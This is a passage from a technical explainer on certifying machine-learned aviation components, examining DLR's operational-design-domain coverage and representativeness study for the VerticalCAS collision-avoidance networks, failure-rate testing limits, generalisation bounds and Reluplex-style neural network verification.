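| Include every full combination | 55,296,000 | 55,296,000 |

An engineer who only had to examine each pair of parameters could draw ten charts, such as error rate against altitude and time, and make them as coarse as they liked. Pairwise coverage normally means covering pairs of values, though, and Stefani and colleagues describe LM-16 as "pairwise combinatorial coverage". A suitable covering array can achieve this with the minimum of 6,000 tests mentioned earlier, which is about one in 9,000 of the full combinations.

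Testing pairs of values seems a poor fit for this system, because whether two aircraft come into conflict depends on altitude, time and vertical rate together. An array of 6,000 tests includes each pair of altitude and time at only one of the own aircraft's 32 vertical rates. Suppose the own aircraft is 400 feet below a level intruder, 10 seconds before closest approach. A steady climb of between 1,800 and 3,000 feet per minute will bring it within 100 feet of the intruder vertically. The array could include each pair of these values in a separate test and still never combine all three to produce the conflict.

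LM-16 also calls for a performance evaluation, but in the 6,000-test array, the measured success rate for any pair of altitude and time would be either 0% or 100%.

The number of combinations also depends on the bin widths. Halving the widths for the four continuous variables would multiply the full combinations by 16, to about 885 million, without changing the aircraft or the network. An applicant could likewise use wider bins to get a higher coverage score.

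The nearest thing to an official worked example is a 2023 report by EASA and Collins Aerospace on formal methods. According to Stefani and colleagues, it proposes dividing the ODD into subspaces and checking that each contains enough examples. But it demonstrates the check on only two categorical parameters, mission type and operating environment, and relies on visual inspection to assess the result. It also doesn't specify how large the subspaces should be.

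### The DLR method, step by step

Stefani and colleagues at DLR chose the strictest interpretation. They require every combination of bins, and then try to make the number manageable by removing combinations that don't need testing. Their method has five steps:

1. Engineers group parameters that describe similar conditions. They might merge the type and intensity of precipitation into one parameter. They then check that the merger hides no dangerous behaviour, for example by temporarily splitting the ranges again.
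2. They work out how the remaining parameters depend on one another. Physics fixes some dependencies exactly, while others appear only as statistical patterns in data.
3. They turn these dependencies into constraints. An exact law can show that a combination is impossible. A statistical pattern can only show that it is rare, so Stefani and colleagues would drop rare combinations only if the certification authority agreed.
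4. They divide each parameter into bins, with narrower bins where small changes matter more for safety.
5. They count the combinations of bins that contain at least one data point.

The coverage is then

r = combinations covered and within the constraints / all combinations within the constraints

and testing is complete only when r = 1. Grouping has to come first because it changes which parameters exist. The method doesn't yet handle purely categorical parameters that have no natural order, which would be a problem for something like the type of ground surface below a drone.

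VerticalCAS has only five variables, so the researchers did not need to group them. They gave each variable bins of equal width to keep the demonstration simple. Julian and Kochenderfer had earlier used segments of varying width when they divided the same kind of space for a safety proof. They split a 6,000-foot altitude range into 380 segments, which were narrowest near the intruder's own altitude, where a small error matters most. With 43 segments for vertical rate and 40 for time, they had 653,600 cells to check for each network.

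The DLR team's reductions, one at a time, were:

| Reduction | Combinations left |
|---|---|
| None | 55,296,000 |
| Treat the previous advisory as one bin | 6,144,000 |
| Treat the intruder's vertical rate as one bin | 192,000 |
| Drop encounters in which the aircraft are diverging vertically | 96,000 |
| Drop altitudes too far away to produce a conflict in time | 76,416 |

The paper's headline figure is a reduction of about 60%, from 192,000 to 76,416. The first two reductions together remove far more, 99.7% of the original combinations.

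### Deriving the altitude limit

The last reduction generalises the earlier example, in which a level intruder more than about 633 feet above or below could not come into conflict within 10 seconds. Let h be the intruder's relative altitude in feet and τ the time to closest approach in seconds. At its maximum rate of 53.3 feet per second, the own aircraft can close a vertical gap by at most 53.3τ feet in that time. The smallest gap it can reach by closest approach is

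|h| − 53.3τ

A near mid-air collision requires a gap of less than 100 feet. So a conflict is possible only if |h| is below 100 + 53.3τ, and since the ODD itself stops at 1,500 feet, the limit is

h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ)

This gives 367 feet at 5 seconds and 1,167 feet at 20 seconds. From about 26 seconds, the limit removes nothing. If the intruder could also climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute, the gap could close twice as fast, and the limit would remove nothing from about 13 seconds.

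The limit's formula discards no state that could produce a conflict, as Stefani and colleagues say, but the claim is slightly inaccurate for the bins. Keeping only the bins whose centres lie within the limit gives exactly the published total of 76,416. In the last second before closest approach, this rule drops the bin from 120 to 150 feet, although an aircraft 130 feet from the intruder's altitude with 0.9 seconds left could still reduce that separation to 82 feet. Keeping every bin that lies at least partly within the limit would make the claim strictly true and add only 1,088 combinations.

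A bigger assumption is that the danger ends at closest approach. Julian and Kochenderfer, whose countdown runs to the loss of horizontal separation, point out that the intruder may then be flying in the same direction at the same speed, so the two aircraft would have to stay apart vertically for some time. Their analysis therefore continued past zero and took another 29 seconds to settle. Under the DLR limit, an intruder 400 feet above at closest approach counts as irrelevant, although the own aircraft could still climb into it if the two were flying side by side.

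### How much of the space the simulations covered

The researchers applied the count to the 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier simulated encounters.

| | Before the constraints | After the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations | 192,000 | 76,416 |
| Covered | 6,455 | 2,001 |
| Coverage | 3.36% | 2.62% |

Coverage fell because the constraints removed more than two-thirds of the covered combinations. The rows in those combinations are not evidence that the remaining ones were tested. They may be partly a sign of success, since two aircraft diverge after a collision avoidance manoeuvre that works.

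Each covered combination had about 300 rows on average, but many were near-duplicates. As calculated earlier, a 95% chance of revealing a 5% error rate requires 59 independent tests. If an authority wanted that many for each combination, the reduced space would need about 4.5 million tests, more than twice the number of rows the simulations produced.

### The previous advisory selects the network

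The reduction by a factor of nine is harder to defend. Stefani and colleagues gave the previous advisory a single bin because it does not describe the geometry of the encounter. They say its role is to keep advisories consistent from one second to the next.

The ODD count leaves out the previous advisory, even though it determines which network runs. Julian and Kochenderfer trained a separate network for each of the nine possible previous advisories, and Christensen and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the DLR team behind the completeness study, describe the same arrangement. A test set could in principle fill all 76,416 combinations using only encounters in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict". It would score 100% without running eight of the nine networks. Decision coverage, an older criterion, would expose the omission if applied to the ordinary code that selects the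 network.

The networks are not interchangeable either. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) describes a mathematical search through the inputs of eight VerticalCAS networks for level intruders, looking for advisories that could lead to a near-collision. (These were larger networks than the ones in Julian and Kochenderfer's 2019 paper.)

| Previous advisory | Result | Regions containing unsafe advisories |
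|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0 |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 7,846 |

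The number of regions does not measure risk, because regions differ in size and some encounters are much rarer than others. Still, testing only the first two networks would have misled a tester about the other six. In one example, the previous advisory was to climb, the network reversed it to a descent, and a near-collision followed six seconds later.

Consistency between successive advisories affects safety. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed for a pilot who reacts up to three seconds late, they could no longer rule out near-collisions, because the networks' advisories kept reversing. A rule against second reversals fixed the problem. An ODD coverage count that ignores the previous advisory cannot show whether the tests included such sequences.

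Restoring the nine values would raise the total from 76,416 to 687,744 combinations. Some of those may be unreachable, and engineers could remove them with further constraints, but they would have to justify the removal explicitly.

Giving the intruder's vertical rate one bin is easier to justify, since every simulated intruder flew level, but even full coverage would then support a claim only about level intruders. In the same mathematical study, a partial search with climbing and descending intruders also found unsafe advisories from the "do not climb" and "do not descend" networks, which were the two that were safe with level intruders. In those examples, the advised vertical rate is relative to the intruder's, which is one of two possible interpretations.

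### Diverging encounters and wrong advisories

The rule that drops diverging encounters removes half of the 192,000 combinations. It relies on the network not turning a harmless encounter into a dangerous one.

For example, an aircraft might be 300 feet below a level intruder and descending at 500 feet per minute, with 15 seconds to closest approach. If it kept descending at that rate, it would pass 425 feet below the intruder. But suppose the network wrongly advises a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute. In Julian and Kochenderfer's model, pilots follow that advisory with an acceleration of at least 8.33 feet per second squared. At the minimum acceleration, the aircraft takes four seconds to reach the required climb rate and is then 33 feet higher than where it started. It climbs another 275 feet in the remaining 11 seconds, which puts it about 8 feet from the intruder's altitude at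 closest approach.

The DLR constraints exclude the start of this encounter from the required tests. Later moments of the same flight would count, because the aircraft are converging by then, but the network has already made its error. A tester who began every scenario with converging aircraft could therefore reach full coverage without observing the error.

The paper says the diverging rule removes only combinations that are provably infeasible or non-critical, but this example shows that it can remove critical ones. An applicant could keep the rule by proving separately that the networks never send a diverging aircraft back towards the intruder. Without that proof, the altitude limit alone leaves 152,832 combinations. Restoring the nine previous advisories as well raises the total to 1,375,488, which is 18 times the published figure and still covers only level intruders.

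A simulator could reach that number, particularly as each flight passes through a new time bin every second. But it is large enough to cast doubt on whether the same approach will scale to a camera-based component with dozens of parameters. Stefani and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and name the larger demonstration as their main next task.

### Measuring coverage without bins

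Other researchers avoid choosing bins by treating test cases as points in a space and measuring the region around them. Hirschle and colleagues (2024) compared several such measures in *Coverage-driven synthetic data generation for machine learning assurance*, and Stefani and colleagues summarise the results.

A convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that encloses all the test points. Coverage is the fraction of the ODD's volume inside the hull. The hull has a clear boundary, but a new test inside it adds nothing to the score, and the calculation becomes impractical with many parameters. The measure is also easy to satisfy. For the three remaining VerticalCAS variables, eight tests at the corners of the range would produce a hull that fills the entire space, while covering only eight of the 192,000 bins.

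A second way to measure coverage is to draw a sphere around each test and add up the spheres' volumes as a share of the ODD. The result depends heavily on the radius and can exceed 100%. If an engineer tests the garden-landing drone at heights of 5, 22.5 and 40 metres, in an ODD that runs from 5 to 40, and treats each test as covering 7 metres on either side, the three 14-metre intervals add up to 42 metres out of 35, or 120%. But half of the lowest interval and half of the highest lie outside the ODD, so the true figure is 80%. With a radius of 3 metres, it would be 34%.

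Hirschle and colleagues proposed two measures. The more promising one uses kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump over each test and adds the bumps together. A low total means there are few tests nearby, so the method shows where coverage is thin. It also works better with many parameters. Someone still has to choose the width of the bumps and decide how low a density counts as a gap, which takes judgement, just as choosing the bins did.

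EASA mentions principal component analysis as a simpler visual check for DM-07-1. It projects the data onto two or three dimensions so that an engineer can look for clusters and empty patches. The check is quick, but conditions that differ only in a discarded dimension overlap in the projection, and an empty patch may correspond to a combination of conditions that the ODD rightly excludes.

For certification, the one clear advantage of bins over all of these is that they give a finite list of missing conditions, in terms such as altitude and vertical rate. An engineer can plan flights to cover those conditions, and an assessor can check the list.

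### Deriving the ODD from data

All of these measures take the ODD as given. Experts usually write it early in development, and for a simple system they can do it well. This is harder when parameters interact in complicated ways, as they do in weather. If the written ODD is wrong, full coverage of it is little evidence that the real operating conditions are covered.

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving the operational design domain (ODD) from recorded conditions. It rejects convex hulls because a hull can include conditions outside the true ODD. For example, a drone might have landed safely on wet paving under a high sun and on dry paving under a low sun. A hull around those flights would include damp paving under a sun at medium height, whether or not the glare there is acceptable.

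Instead, they give each recorded condition its own zone of influence. The affinity between a new condition x and the recorded condition i is

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ · Σ dⱼ² / wⱼ²)

where dⱼ is the difference between the two in parameter j, wⱼ is a width for that parameter, and the sum runs over all parameters. Affinity is 1 at the recorded condition and falls towards 0 with distance. The method then combines the affinities to all the recorded conditions:

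α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · …

A condition x belongs to the ODD if α(x), its combined affinity to the recorded conditions, reaches a threshold. For example, if a condition differs from each of two recorded conditions by exactly one width in one parameter, its affinity to each is 0.61 and its combined affinity is 0.85. The threshold is based on recorded conditions that were held back, with a documented allowance for wrongly excluding some of them. If engineers also have examples of conditions that are definitely outside the ODD, the method shrinks the nearby zones until all of those examples are excluded.

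The result doesn't depend on the order of the data, so an authority could reproduce it. The method doesn't use neural networks to detect unfamiliar inputs, partly because such a detector would need its own ODD and safety argument. One weakness is that the widths treat the parameters as independent within a small neighbourhood. Where they are not, the boundary will be somewhat wrong, and more data may not correct it.

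According to Stefani and colleagues, Höhndorf and colleagues (2024) statistically model how operating parameters vary together, so that engineers can focus on realistic combinations when estimating the probability of failure. This doesn't reduce the number of combinations to cover if the authority insists on all of them, but it can help engineers decide which gaps to fill first.

Measuring completeness against any ODD derived from data risks circularity. If engineers draw the boundary around the conditions they have recorded, those records will cover the ODD well almost by construction. A drone company that had never flown in fog would get an ODD without fog and a high coverage score. That is acceptable if the drone really does not fly in fog, but misleading if nobody compares the ODD with the weather on the planned routes. Christensen and colleagues also merge near-duplicate records, so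 a condition seen once shapes the boundary as much as one seen a thousand times. The boundary therefore shows where data exist, but not how much evidence supports each part of it.

### What a covered bin means

Stefani and colleagues treat a covered bin as tested, not as shown to be safe. They compare coverage to the first of software researcher Jeffrey Voas's three conditions for a test to reveal a fault: the test has to run the faulty code, the fault has to disturb the program's internal state, and the disturbance has to reach an observable output.

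A test of VerticalCAS reveals a fault only if the encounter falls in a region where the network's scores are wrong, the error is large enough to change the highest-scoring advisory, and the tester recognises the new advisory as a mistake. Filling every bin helps only with the first condition. The number of filled bins also measures coverage of the inputs only. Encounters in neighbouring bins can produce very different activity inside the network, and encounters that look quite different can produce nearly the same activity.

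Stefani and colleagues suggest combining the count with fault injection to learn more about each region. Engineers deliberately introduce faults into the system and check whether the tests in each bin detect them.

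## Representativeness and failure rates: what a covered test set does not show

A test set that covers the whole ODD includes every condition on the engineers' list, but it does not show how often the component will fail in service. The failure rate also depends on how often each condition occurs. EASA therefore wants data to be not only complete but also representative, meaning that they follow the distribution expected in operation.

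Suppose engineers divide the ODD of the garden-landing drone into ten bins. The network misjudges 1% of landing sites in nine of the bins and 30% in the tenth, wet grass under a low sun, where only one landing in 1,000 happens. In service, the network would misjudge the site in 1.03% of landings.

| Test set of 1,000 images | Expected error rate in the test | Chance of no image from the tenth bin |
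|---|---|---|
| 100 images from each bin | 3.9% | 0% |
| Random images from real landings | 1.03% | 37% |

The full-coverage test set overstates the error rate almost fourfold. If half of all landings were on wet grass under a low sun, the true rate would be 15.5%, and the same test set would greatly understate it. The random sample gives a good estimate of the average error rate, but it has only a 26% chance of containing a failure from the dangerous bin.

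Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a similar example, in a report on testing obstacle detection for trains. A classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is 90.7%. Both testers could have found this figure by weighting their results:

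error rate in service = Σ (share of operations in bin b) × (error rate in bin b)

Engineers can therefore estimate the failure rate from a test set designed for coverage, provided they know how common each bin is. The error rate should also be roughly the same throughout each bin. Wiesbrock recommends dividing the bins until that is likely, but concedes that doing so systematically is hardly feasible.

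An acceptable average can also hide an unacceptable result for one group. Wiesbrock imagines a detector that is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It could meet this target on average while missing people with dark skin twice as often as the target allows, if it almost never missed people with light skin. The remedy is to set and test a target for each group.

### Checking data against a distribution

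EASA's anticipated method for checking representativeness is DM-07-2. Applicants verify that they sampled the data independently and in the right proportions. For simple parameters such as altitude, time of day or image brightness, EASA names three statistical tests:

- The Z-test compares an average with its expected value.
- The chi-squared test compares the number of data points in each bin with the number expected.
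- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the observed and expected shares of data below any given value.

EASA advises applicants to set requirements for choosing and verifying the technique first, so that they do not justify their choice after seeing the results. It also warns that simple parameters may not describe images in enough detail, because nobody can list every possible background. One alternative is a function that estimates the probability that a data set comes from the right distribution. Engineers check that it gives high values for suitable data sets and low values for unsuitable ones. They do not have to label the images, but they need examples of unsuitable data, and the function may not detect kinds that they did not include.

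ForMuLA, the 2023 report by EASA and Collins Aerospace, includes an early trial of such tests. According to Stefani and colleagues, the trial used a model that predicts how long equipment will last (its remaining useful life). The researchers compared the durations of individual flight regimes with the bell curves specified in the ODD, mainly using the chi-squared test, which gave a pass or fail. They found that the test could reject data that looked like a good match, that its result could change with the significance level, and that it became less reliable when bins held few data points.

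### Choosing a target distribution

Stefani and colleagues at DLR, by contrast, had 1.97 million rows of simulated data for each of HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. In a companion to their completeness study, they propose a way to compare the distribution of each operational design domain (ODD) parameter with a target distribution.

Engineers take the target from real-world data if they can. If they can't, they use representative simulations, then a physically reasonable assumption, then expert knowledge or an existing standard. If none of these is available, they mark the parameter as undefined and investigate further. They record the reason for each choice.

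For the demonstration, the researchers relied on expert knowledge and engineering assumptions. They assumed the aircraft's vertical rate was normally distributed, because extreme climbs and descents are rare. They assumed the time to closest approach was uniformly distributed, because a simulator that records a countdown at regular intervals produces about the same number of rows of data for each second.

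### Measuring the mismatch

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the observed distribution Q is from the target P:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ Pᵢ · ln(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

Here Pᵢ and Qᵢ are the target and observed shares in bin i. The divergence is zero when the distributions match, and it grows quickly when the data lack something that the target says is common. Cramér's V, as the researchers define it for this purpose, is based on the chi-squared statistic χ² and the number of data points n:

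V = √(χ² / n) = √(Σ (Qᵢ − Pᵢ)² / Pᵢ)

For example, suppose engineers sort encounters by the vertical gap between the aircraft:

| Vertical gap | Target P | Observed Q | Contribution to D | Contribution to V² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 feet | 50% | 70% | −0.168 | 0.080 |
| 500 to 1,500 feet | 30% | 25% | 0.055 | 0.008 |
| Over 1,500 feet | 20% | 5% | 0.277 | 0.113 |
| Total | | | 0.164 | 0.201 |

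So D is 0.16 and V is √0.201, or 0.45. Most of D comes from the shortage of encounters with a large gap. If there were no such encounters, D would be infinite. To avoid this, the researchers give every empty bin a share of one in a million. The empty bin would then contribute about 2.4 to D, though this figure depends on the share they chose.

EASA sets no limits for either measure, so Stefani and colleagues suggest their own:

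| Rating | D | V |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

The example rates "moderate" on D but "fail" on V. The two scales can rate the same data differently because D is roughly V²/2 when the differences are small. A V of 0.3, where "poor" begins, corresponds to a D of about 0.045, which is still "excellent".

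### Why the chi-squared test failed

The chi-squared statistic equals n × V², so it grows with the amount of data even if the mismatch stays the same. If the observed shares in the example were 50.2%, 29.9% and 19.9%, almost exactly on target, 10,000 data points would give a χ² of about 0.16, far below the usual limit of 5.99 for three bins. With 1.97 million data points, χ² would be about 32, and the test would reject the data.

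When Stefani and colleagues applied the test, it also rejected every parameter, even the time to closest approach, which matched its target almost perfectly. They concluded that the test cannot serve as a pass criterion for such large data sets, and used D and V instead.

The size of the data set may not be the only cause. The test also assumes independent data points, and the near-duplicate rows within each simulated encounter break that assumption. Switching to Cramér's V does not correct for the dependence between rows.

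### Results for each parameter

Under the proposed method, a parameter passes if every bin contains at least one data point and both measures are within the chosen limits. The results were:

| System | Parameter | Target | Bins filled | D | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS | Relative altitude | Normal | 89.65% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
| VerticalCAS | Own vertical rate | Normal | 64.35% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
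| VerticalCAS | Time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.001 (excellent) |
| HorizontalCAS | Distance to intruder | Uniform | 100% | 0.02 (excellent) | 0.02 (excellent) |
| HorizontalCAS | Bearing to intruder | Uniform | 99.41% | 1.12 (fail) | 0.28 (moderate) |
| HorizontalCAS | Relative heading | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.56 (fail) |
| HorizontalCAS | Intruder speed | Uniform | 100% | 0.04 (excellent) | 0.02 (excellent) |
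| HorizontalCAS | Time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.002 (excellent) | 0.006 (excellent) |

Filling bins is not enough, as the example of relative altitude shows. The data filled almost 90% of the bins between −2,800 and 2,800 feet, but most of the encounters were within 500 feet of the intruder's altitude. The target distribution was much more spread out.

The ratings depend heavily on the assumed targets. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that realistic encounters cluster at small relative altitudes, so altitude may have failed partly because its target was poor. The excellent result for time is also weak evidence, because recording a countdown at regular intervals almost inevitably produces a uniform distribution.

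The published values of V also do not appear to follow the stated formula. With a V of 0.17, the divergence for relative altitude could not exceed about 0.4, but it is reported as 1.04. Several other results fit if the researchers also divided χ² by the number of bins minus one, and their discussion mentions dividing by the "degrees of freedom". If they did, the stated formula would give values about ten times the published ones for the parameters with 100 bins. Altitude, vertical rate and bearing would then fail on both measures, and distance would drop from "excellent" to "moderate".

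The method checks only one parameter at a time. Suppose the aircraft should start above the intruder in half of the encounters and below it in the other half, and should climb in half and descend in half. A test set could match both targets and still contain no converging encounters, if every aircraft that started above the intruder climbed and every one that started below it descended. Wiesbrock's method addresses this by modelling how conditions depend on one another, but engineers then have to specify and justify those dependencies as well.

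The MLEAP project found no simple solution either. A consortium of Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis carried out the project under EASA's management. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* (2024) identifies more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness. None of the methods tested could isolate even some of these factors, and every method needed careful expert analysis.

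### What failure-free testing can establish

Even a perfectly representative test set supports only a limited claim about rare failures. As in the earlier example of the missed wire, a component that fails each independent test with probability p has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of passing n tests in a row. To rule out a given p with 95% confidence, engineers need that chance to be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

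After n tests without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/n. Similarly, if failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of no failure in T hours is e^(−λT), so testers need at least 3/λ hours without a failure to claim with the same confidence that the rate is below λ.

| Failure condition | Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one aircraft flying continuously |
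|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

A single failure during the test would raise the last requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. If the engineers retrained the network to correct the failure, the earlier hours would no longer count directly, because the retrained network would be a different one.

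Butler and Finelli of NASA made this argument about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. At their target rate of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, even with 10,000 copies running at once.

They also examined whether testers could save time by correcting bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of correction. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 corrections, but finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

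Butler and Finelli found an exception. A system that receives one input a month would need only about 16 days of testing if each input takes a tenth of a second to test. Flight control software, by contrast, processes ten or more inputs per second.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that the reliability anyone can justify scientifically is "relatively modest". Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini write that if testers know nothing about a program's failure rate beforehand, then after T hours without a failure they can claim only an even chance that it will run another T hours without one. To claim much more, they need strong evidence from outside the test.

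For ordinary software, that evidence comes from development assurance. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) argues that machine learning software needs new methods of safety analysis, and considers whether engineers could adapt probabilistic ones.

### From errors in images to failures in flight

A network's error rate is usually given per image or per advisory, while a safety target is given per flight or per hour. If any single error causes a system failure, and the system processes K inputs per hour, Butler and Finelli's formula for the probability of failure within t hours is

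P(failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ Kpt

where p is the error probability per input and the approximation holds when the result is small. At ten inputs per second, their mission target requires p to be below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. No image classifier comes close to this, so designers need a system that can tolerate individual errors.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyzes such a design. A system on a taxiing aircraft uses a camera to detect "No Entry" signs and alerts the crew if the aircraft approaches one. A missed alert is a minor failure condition because the pilots are also watching for signs. The safety analysis allows the learned component to miss a sign in at most 2 in 10,000 taxi operations.

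The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and the system confirms a sign if it appears in at least six detections. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more images. If the misses are independent, each with probability p, then

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The target allows p to be as high as 12.4%, and Pai sets the requirement at 10%. At that level, the system would miss about one sign in 20,000, although the network misses one image in ten.

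However, successive images of the same sign are not independent. If glare hides the sign in one frame, it probably hides it in the next. In the extreme case, the network would either detect the sign in all 12 images or miss it in all 12, and the system would miss one sign in ten, about 2,000 times the rate calculated for independent errors.

A much smaller correlation is enough to push the failure rate above the target. Suppose glare affects 1% of approaches, and the network misses 70% of images in those approaches and 9.4% in the others. Its average miss rate is still 10%, but the system would fail in about 0.9% of approaches, 44 times the target rate.

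Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated, but says the independence assumption serves only to set the requirements. Engineers must then verify the component with real, correlated sequences. This is reasonable, as long as they test the whole approach and not only the per-image miss rate. By the 3/n rule, they would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign. Pai also leaves false alarms to future work. Requiring fewer detections would make missed signs rarer, but would probably cause more false alarms.

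Collision avoidance has the same problem. A wrong advisory may do little harm if the network corrects it a second later, but the network can make the same mistake in neighbouring states. Engineers therefore need to estimate the probability of failure over a whole encounter and multiply it by the number of encounters per flight hour. For example, if encounters occurred once in 1,000 hours and the system failed in one of every 10,000 encounters, it would fail once in 10 million hours. About 30,000 representative, failure-free encounters could support the one-in-10,000 figure, but the hourly failure rate would also depend on the encounter rate and on how realistic the simulator was.

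### Generalisation bounds

Under objective LM-04, EASA expects applicants to provide generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model may perform on new data than it did during development. Let E_in be the error on the training data and E_out the expected error in operation. A bound then has the form

P(|E_out − E_in| < ε) > 1 − δ

where ε is the largest acceptable gap and δ is the probability that the statement is wrong. A related objective, LM-14, calls for checking the bound on the test data.

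One classic bound depends on the number of training examples N and the model's VC dimension d, a measure of how complicated a pattern it can fit:

|E_out − E_in| < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

For a small network with a VC dimension of 3,000, trained on a million examples, this bound allows a gap of up to 14 percentage points with δ = 0.001. Reducing the gap to one point would take about 370 million examples. For a model with a VC dimension of 10 million, trained on 10 million examples, the bound is 83 points, which is practically useless. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks unless applicants have an unreasonable amount of data.

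Applicants can get a tighter bound from a separate test set, because it does not depend on the model's complexity. Pai uses one that requires

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent test examples. For the sign detector, Pai chooses δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.012, which is half the difference between the required miss rate of 10% and the maximum of 12.4%. This gives 26,393 images. If the 12 images from each approach were nearly identical, engineers might need almost that many separate approaches. Halving ε would quadruple the number, so this method cannot reach a target such as 10⁻⁹ either.

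In the experiments in EASA's MLEAP report, generalisation bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. The report also notes that some bounds based on the size of a network's weights give better scores to models that generalise worse. It recommends combining bounds with other evidence, including simulations, hypothesis tests and an analysis of the errors themselves. A model with 95% accuracy might make isolated errors that the system can tolerate, or it might fail on every image of one runway.

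## Proofs over whole regions and safeguards in flight

A test shows what a network does at one input, so even a test set that fills every bin leaves other inputs untested. Engineers can try to cover these with a proof that applies to every input in a region. They can also accept that some errors will remain, and design the aircraft so that a simpler system takes over when the network goes wrong.

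### How a verifier works

An engineer gives a verifier a network, a range for each input (together called a box) and a property that the outputs should have. The verifier searches the box for an input whose output violates the property. It returns either a violating input, called a counterexample, or a proof that none exists. If it runs out of time, the property is neither proved nor disproved.

Suppose a tiny network estimates the vertical gap between two aircraft from their altitudes a and b, in thousands of feet above some base height. It has two ReLU units, h₁ and h₂, and one output, y:

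h₁ = max(0, a − b)

h₂ = max(0, b − a)

y = h₁ + h₂

Both altitudes lie between 0 and 1, and the engineer wants a proof that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method, interval bounds, carries the range of each quantity through the network layer by layer:

| Quantity | Whole box | Half where a ≥ b | Half where a ≤ b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a − b | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 |
| h₁ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
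| h₂ | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| y | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

For the whole box, the bound on y is 2, which is too loose to prove the property. The bound is loose because the intervals treat h₁ and h₂ separately, although the two cannot both be large. Splitting the box in two makes the proof possible, because one unit is off in each half and y stays at or below 1. If the engineer had asked for a proof that y never exceeds 0.8, the verifier could have returned the counterexample a = 1, b = 0. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it.

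As with activation patterns, the number of cases can double with every unit that might be on or off. Better bounds avoid many of the splits. Let z = a − b. When z is between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is at most (1 + z)/2, and max(0, −z) is at most (1 − z)/2. These linear bounds add up to 1, which proves that y is at most 1 without any splitting.

### Proofs about collision avoidance networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made the method practical for an aviation network. Earlier verifiers had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve sets of linear constraints. It allows a ReLU unit's input and output to be temporarily inconsistent while it searches for a solution, and considers separate cases only for units it has to correct repeatedly.

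Katz and colleagues tried it on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU units:

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays on the right side of a threshold | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 unfinished |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples |
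| With an intruder directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | 84 proofs |
| Six further properties, such as a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 for each property | 4 proofs, 1 counterexample, 1 unfinished |

One of the single-network proofs took 50 hours. The counterexample in the last row was a real discrepancy between a network and the table it was meant to reproduce. The engineers had written the wrong property for the second row, and its 35 counterexamples turned out to be acceptable behaviour, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away.

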